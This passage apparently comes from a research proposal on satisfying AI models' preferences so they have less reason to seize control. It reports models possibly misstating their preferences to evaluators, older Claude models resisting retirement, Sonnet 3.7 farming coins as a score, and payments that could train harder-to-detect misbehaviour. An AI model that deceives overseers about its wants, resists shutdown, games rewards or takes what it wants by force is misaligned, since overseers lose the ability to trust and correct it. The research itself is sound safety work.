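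Models may also deny having any such preferences. The proposal's author asked Claude Opus 4.6 about the Stamp Act of 1765 and offered it either a $50 donation to charity, plus $5 for a good answer, or a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. In one conversation it chose the donation but denied having a lasting desire for money or praise. In another it rejected the choice, and a summary of its reasoning included "I'm not a reward-seeker that secretly wants a number to go up".

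The author suggests the model may have thought such preferences were unwelcome. It had read a draft of the proposal, so it knew what the question was meant to find. Two conversations aren't enough to tell whether its denial was accurate. Redwood Research proposes relying on choices made during real tasks, always making the promised payments, and treating easily satisfied preferences as no more shameful than hunger.

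Changes between models raise the same difficulty. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026) reports that older Claude models were strongly averse to being retired and that newer ones are much less so. Newer models may care less, or they may have learned to say so.

### Would granting a preference strengthen it?

Giving a model what it prefers might strengthen that preference. But if its weights stay fixed, only the record of what it received earlier can change its later choices. Calculating an update and then discarding it doesn't change the weights.

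If the payments do train the model, the effect depends on what they reward. Under the simple learning rule described earlier, a reward of 1 for every possible action produces updates that cancel out on average, so it strengthens no particular action. But developers would withhold payment when they caught misbehaviour, so training would again favour misbehaviour that is harder to detect. Developers therefore have a strong reason to keep the payments out of the training of any model they use.

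Evidence is mixed on whether reinforcement learning strengthens reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues found a large increase in OpenAI's o3. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to replicate the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. The models differ in many ways, so the increase in o3 may depend on details of its training. Neither study tested what happens when developers repeatedly grant a preference.

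Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, denies in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026) that AI systems have innate preferences and argues that training them to expect rights and protections will make them much harder to control. Even if a model starts with no preferences, training could produce behaviour that looks like a preference. This worry applies more to what developers teach a model about itself than to a payment that leaves its weights unchanged.

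Developers could look for such an effect by repeating the indifference test. If a model was once indifferent between $49.50 and a gamble, but later required $80 to be indifferent to the same gamble, it would have become harder to satisfy, though its preference for the first dollar might be no stronger than before.

### Coins that never lose their value

In some sessions of Tagliabue and Dung's four-room experiment, the models earned coins for entering rooms instead of spending them. After a model had read four letters, it earned 2 coins for entering its favourite room, 20 for the room of criticism and 10 for either of the others.

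| Model | Favourite letters, no coins | Favourite letters, coins as reward | Average coins at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 33% | 120 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 25% | 324 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 19% | 1,150 |

Sonnet 3.7 kept entering and leaving the room of criticism, often without reading anything. At 20 coins per entry, 1,150 coins is nearly 60 entries in a 10-minute session. The coins had no stated use that would determine how many were enough, so a model that treated them as a score had no reason to stop.

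In one run, Opus 4 stopped in the hallway and wrote that it had to "resist the temptation to simply accumulate coins by revisiting rooms". It later entered a room to try to break the deadlock, but read nothing and returned to the hallway for the rest of the session. It finished with 42 coins, the fewest of its ten runs. This looks more like restraint than satiation, because the model described the coins as a continuing temptation. The behavior was also unusual. In the next run, Opus 4 went in and out of the room of criticism until it had 306 coins.

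The models sometimes stopped reading even without coins. Sonnet 4 would read several letters, then write long reflections describing "a curious state of completion". The model may have been satiated, or it may have lost track of how many letters remained, because the software kept only the last 100 actions in its context. An experimenter could test which explanation is right by reminding the model of the unread letters and offering it one more.

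### Leaving the conversation

A model that can end a conversation has a very simple form of control over its inputs. In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) gave models this option as a tool, as a phrase they could write, and as a direct question about whether they wanted to leave. Three open-weight models continued real conversations between people and systems such as ChatGPT, answering each user message in turn.

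The models left 0.28–32% of the conversations, depending on the model and the method. These rates are probably too high. Models left more often when a different model had written the earlier replies, which may have inflated the rates up to fourfold, and the direct question produced false positives. After correcting for both, Ensign and colleagues estimate rates of 0.06–7%.

They also wrote 1,630 test messages based on the kinds of situations that models had left. The median rate of leaving was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for open-weight models.

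Leaving was partly separate from refusing. Models left up to 13% of the real conversations without refusing the request. Jailbreaks made two Qwen models refuse less but leave more. Qwen also sometimes left after a user correctly pointed out a mistake, apparently because it had lost confidence in its answers.

A model's wish to avoid a conversation has a limit, because once the model leaves, it has nothing more to avoid there. But the rates at which models left don't show how strong the wish is, since they gave up nothing by leaving.

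Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) announced a restricted version of this option in the company's consumer chat products. Claude may end a conversation only if the user asks or after several attempts to redirect it have failed. It must not do so when someone may be at imminent risk of harm. The user can immediately start a new conversation or continue the old one by editing an earlier message.

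Anthropic expected most users never to notice that Claude can end conversations. In The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, a reporter tried to trigger the feature, but Claude kept talking. In October 2026, Goa noted in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* that there were still no published figures on how often Claude uses it. Without figures over time, nobody outside the company can tell whether Claude's use of it has grown. Even if it has, the cause could be new models, looser rules or more abusive users.

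### What tips the balance

Easy access can satisfy an agent only if the input loses value as the agent gets more of it. Food loses value this way, but coins and scores may not. People who limit their own screen time in advance seem to expect that a plentiful feed won't satisfy them. The designer of an artificial agent can sometimes build in a limit by rewarding only the first few units.

Tolerance raises the amount that counts as enough. Keramati and Gutkin show how tolerance can develop through learning. In one experiment, animals received alcohol after a cue. At first the alcohol lowered their body temperature, but over eight days they learned to warm up in response to the cue, and the drop disappeared. When the cue came without alcohol, their temperature rose above normal. An animal with such tolerance needs a larger dose for the same effect, as in Koob's account of escalation.

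What an agent does once it has had enough depends on its other options. The capped agent returned to its task because an hour of work was worth 2 to it. If the work had been worth nothing, gaining control would have left the agent idle for 4.5 more hours. An agent can also switch to an alternative before it has had enough, as most of the rats that had learned to take cocaine did when they could choose sweetened water instead.

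Learning affects how long satiation lasts. A model with fixed weights and no memory starts each conversation with the same unsatisfied preference, so developers would have to satisfy it every time, but the amount required should not increase. A model that remembers developers giving it what it wanted has more reason to trust that they will do so again, and so less reason to take it by force. If the model also trains on what it obtains, its preferences may change, and the amount that once satisfied it may no longer be enough.
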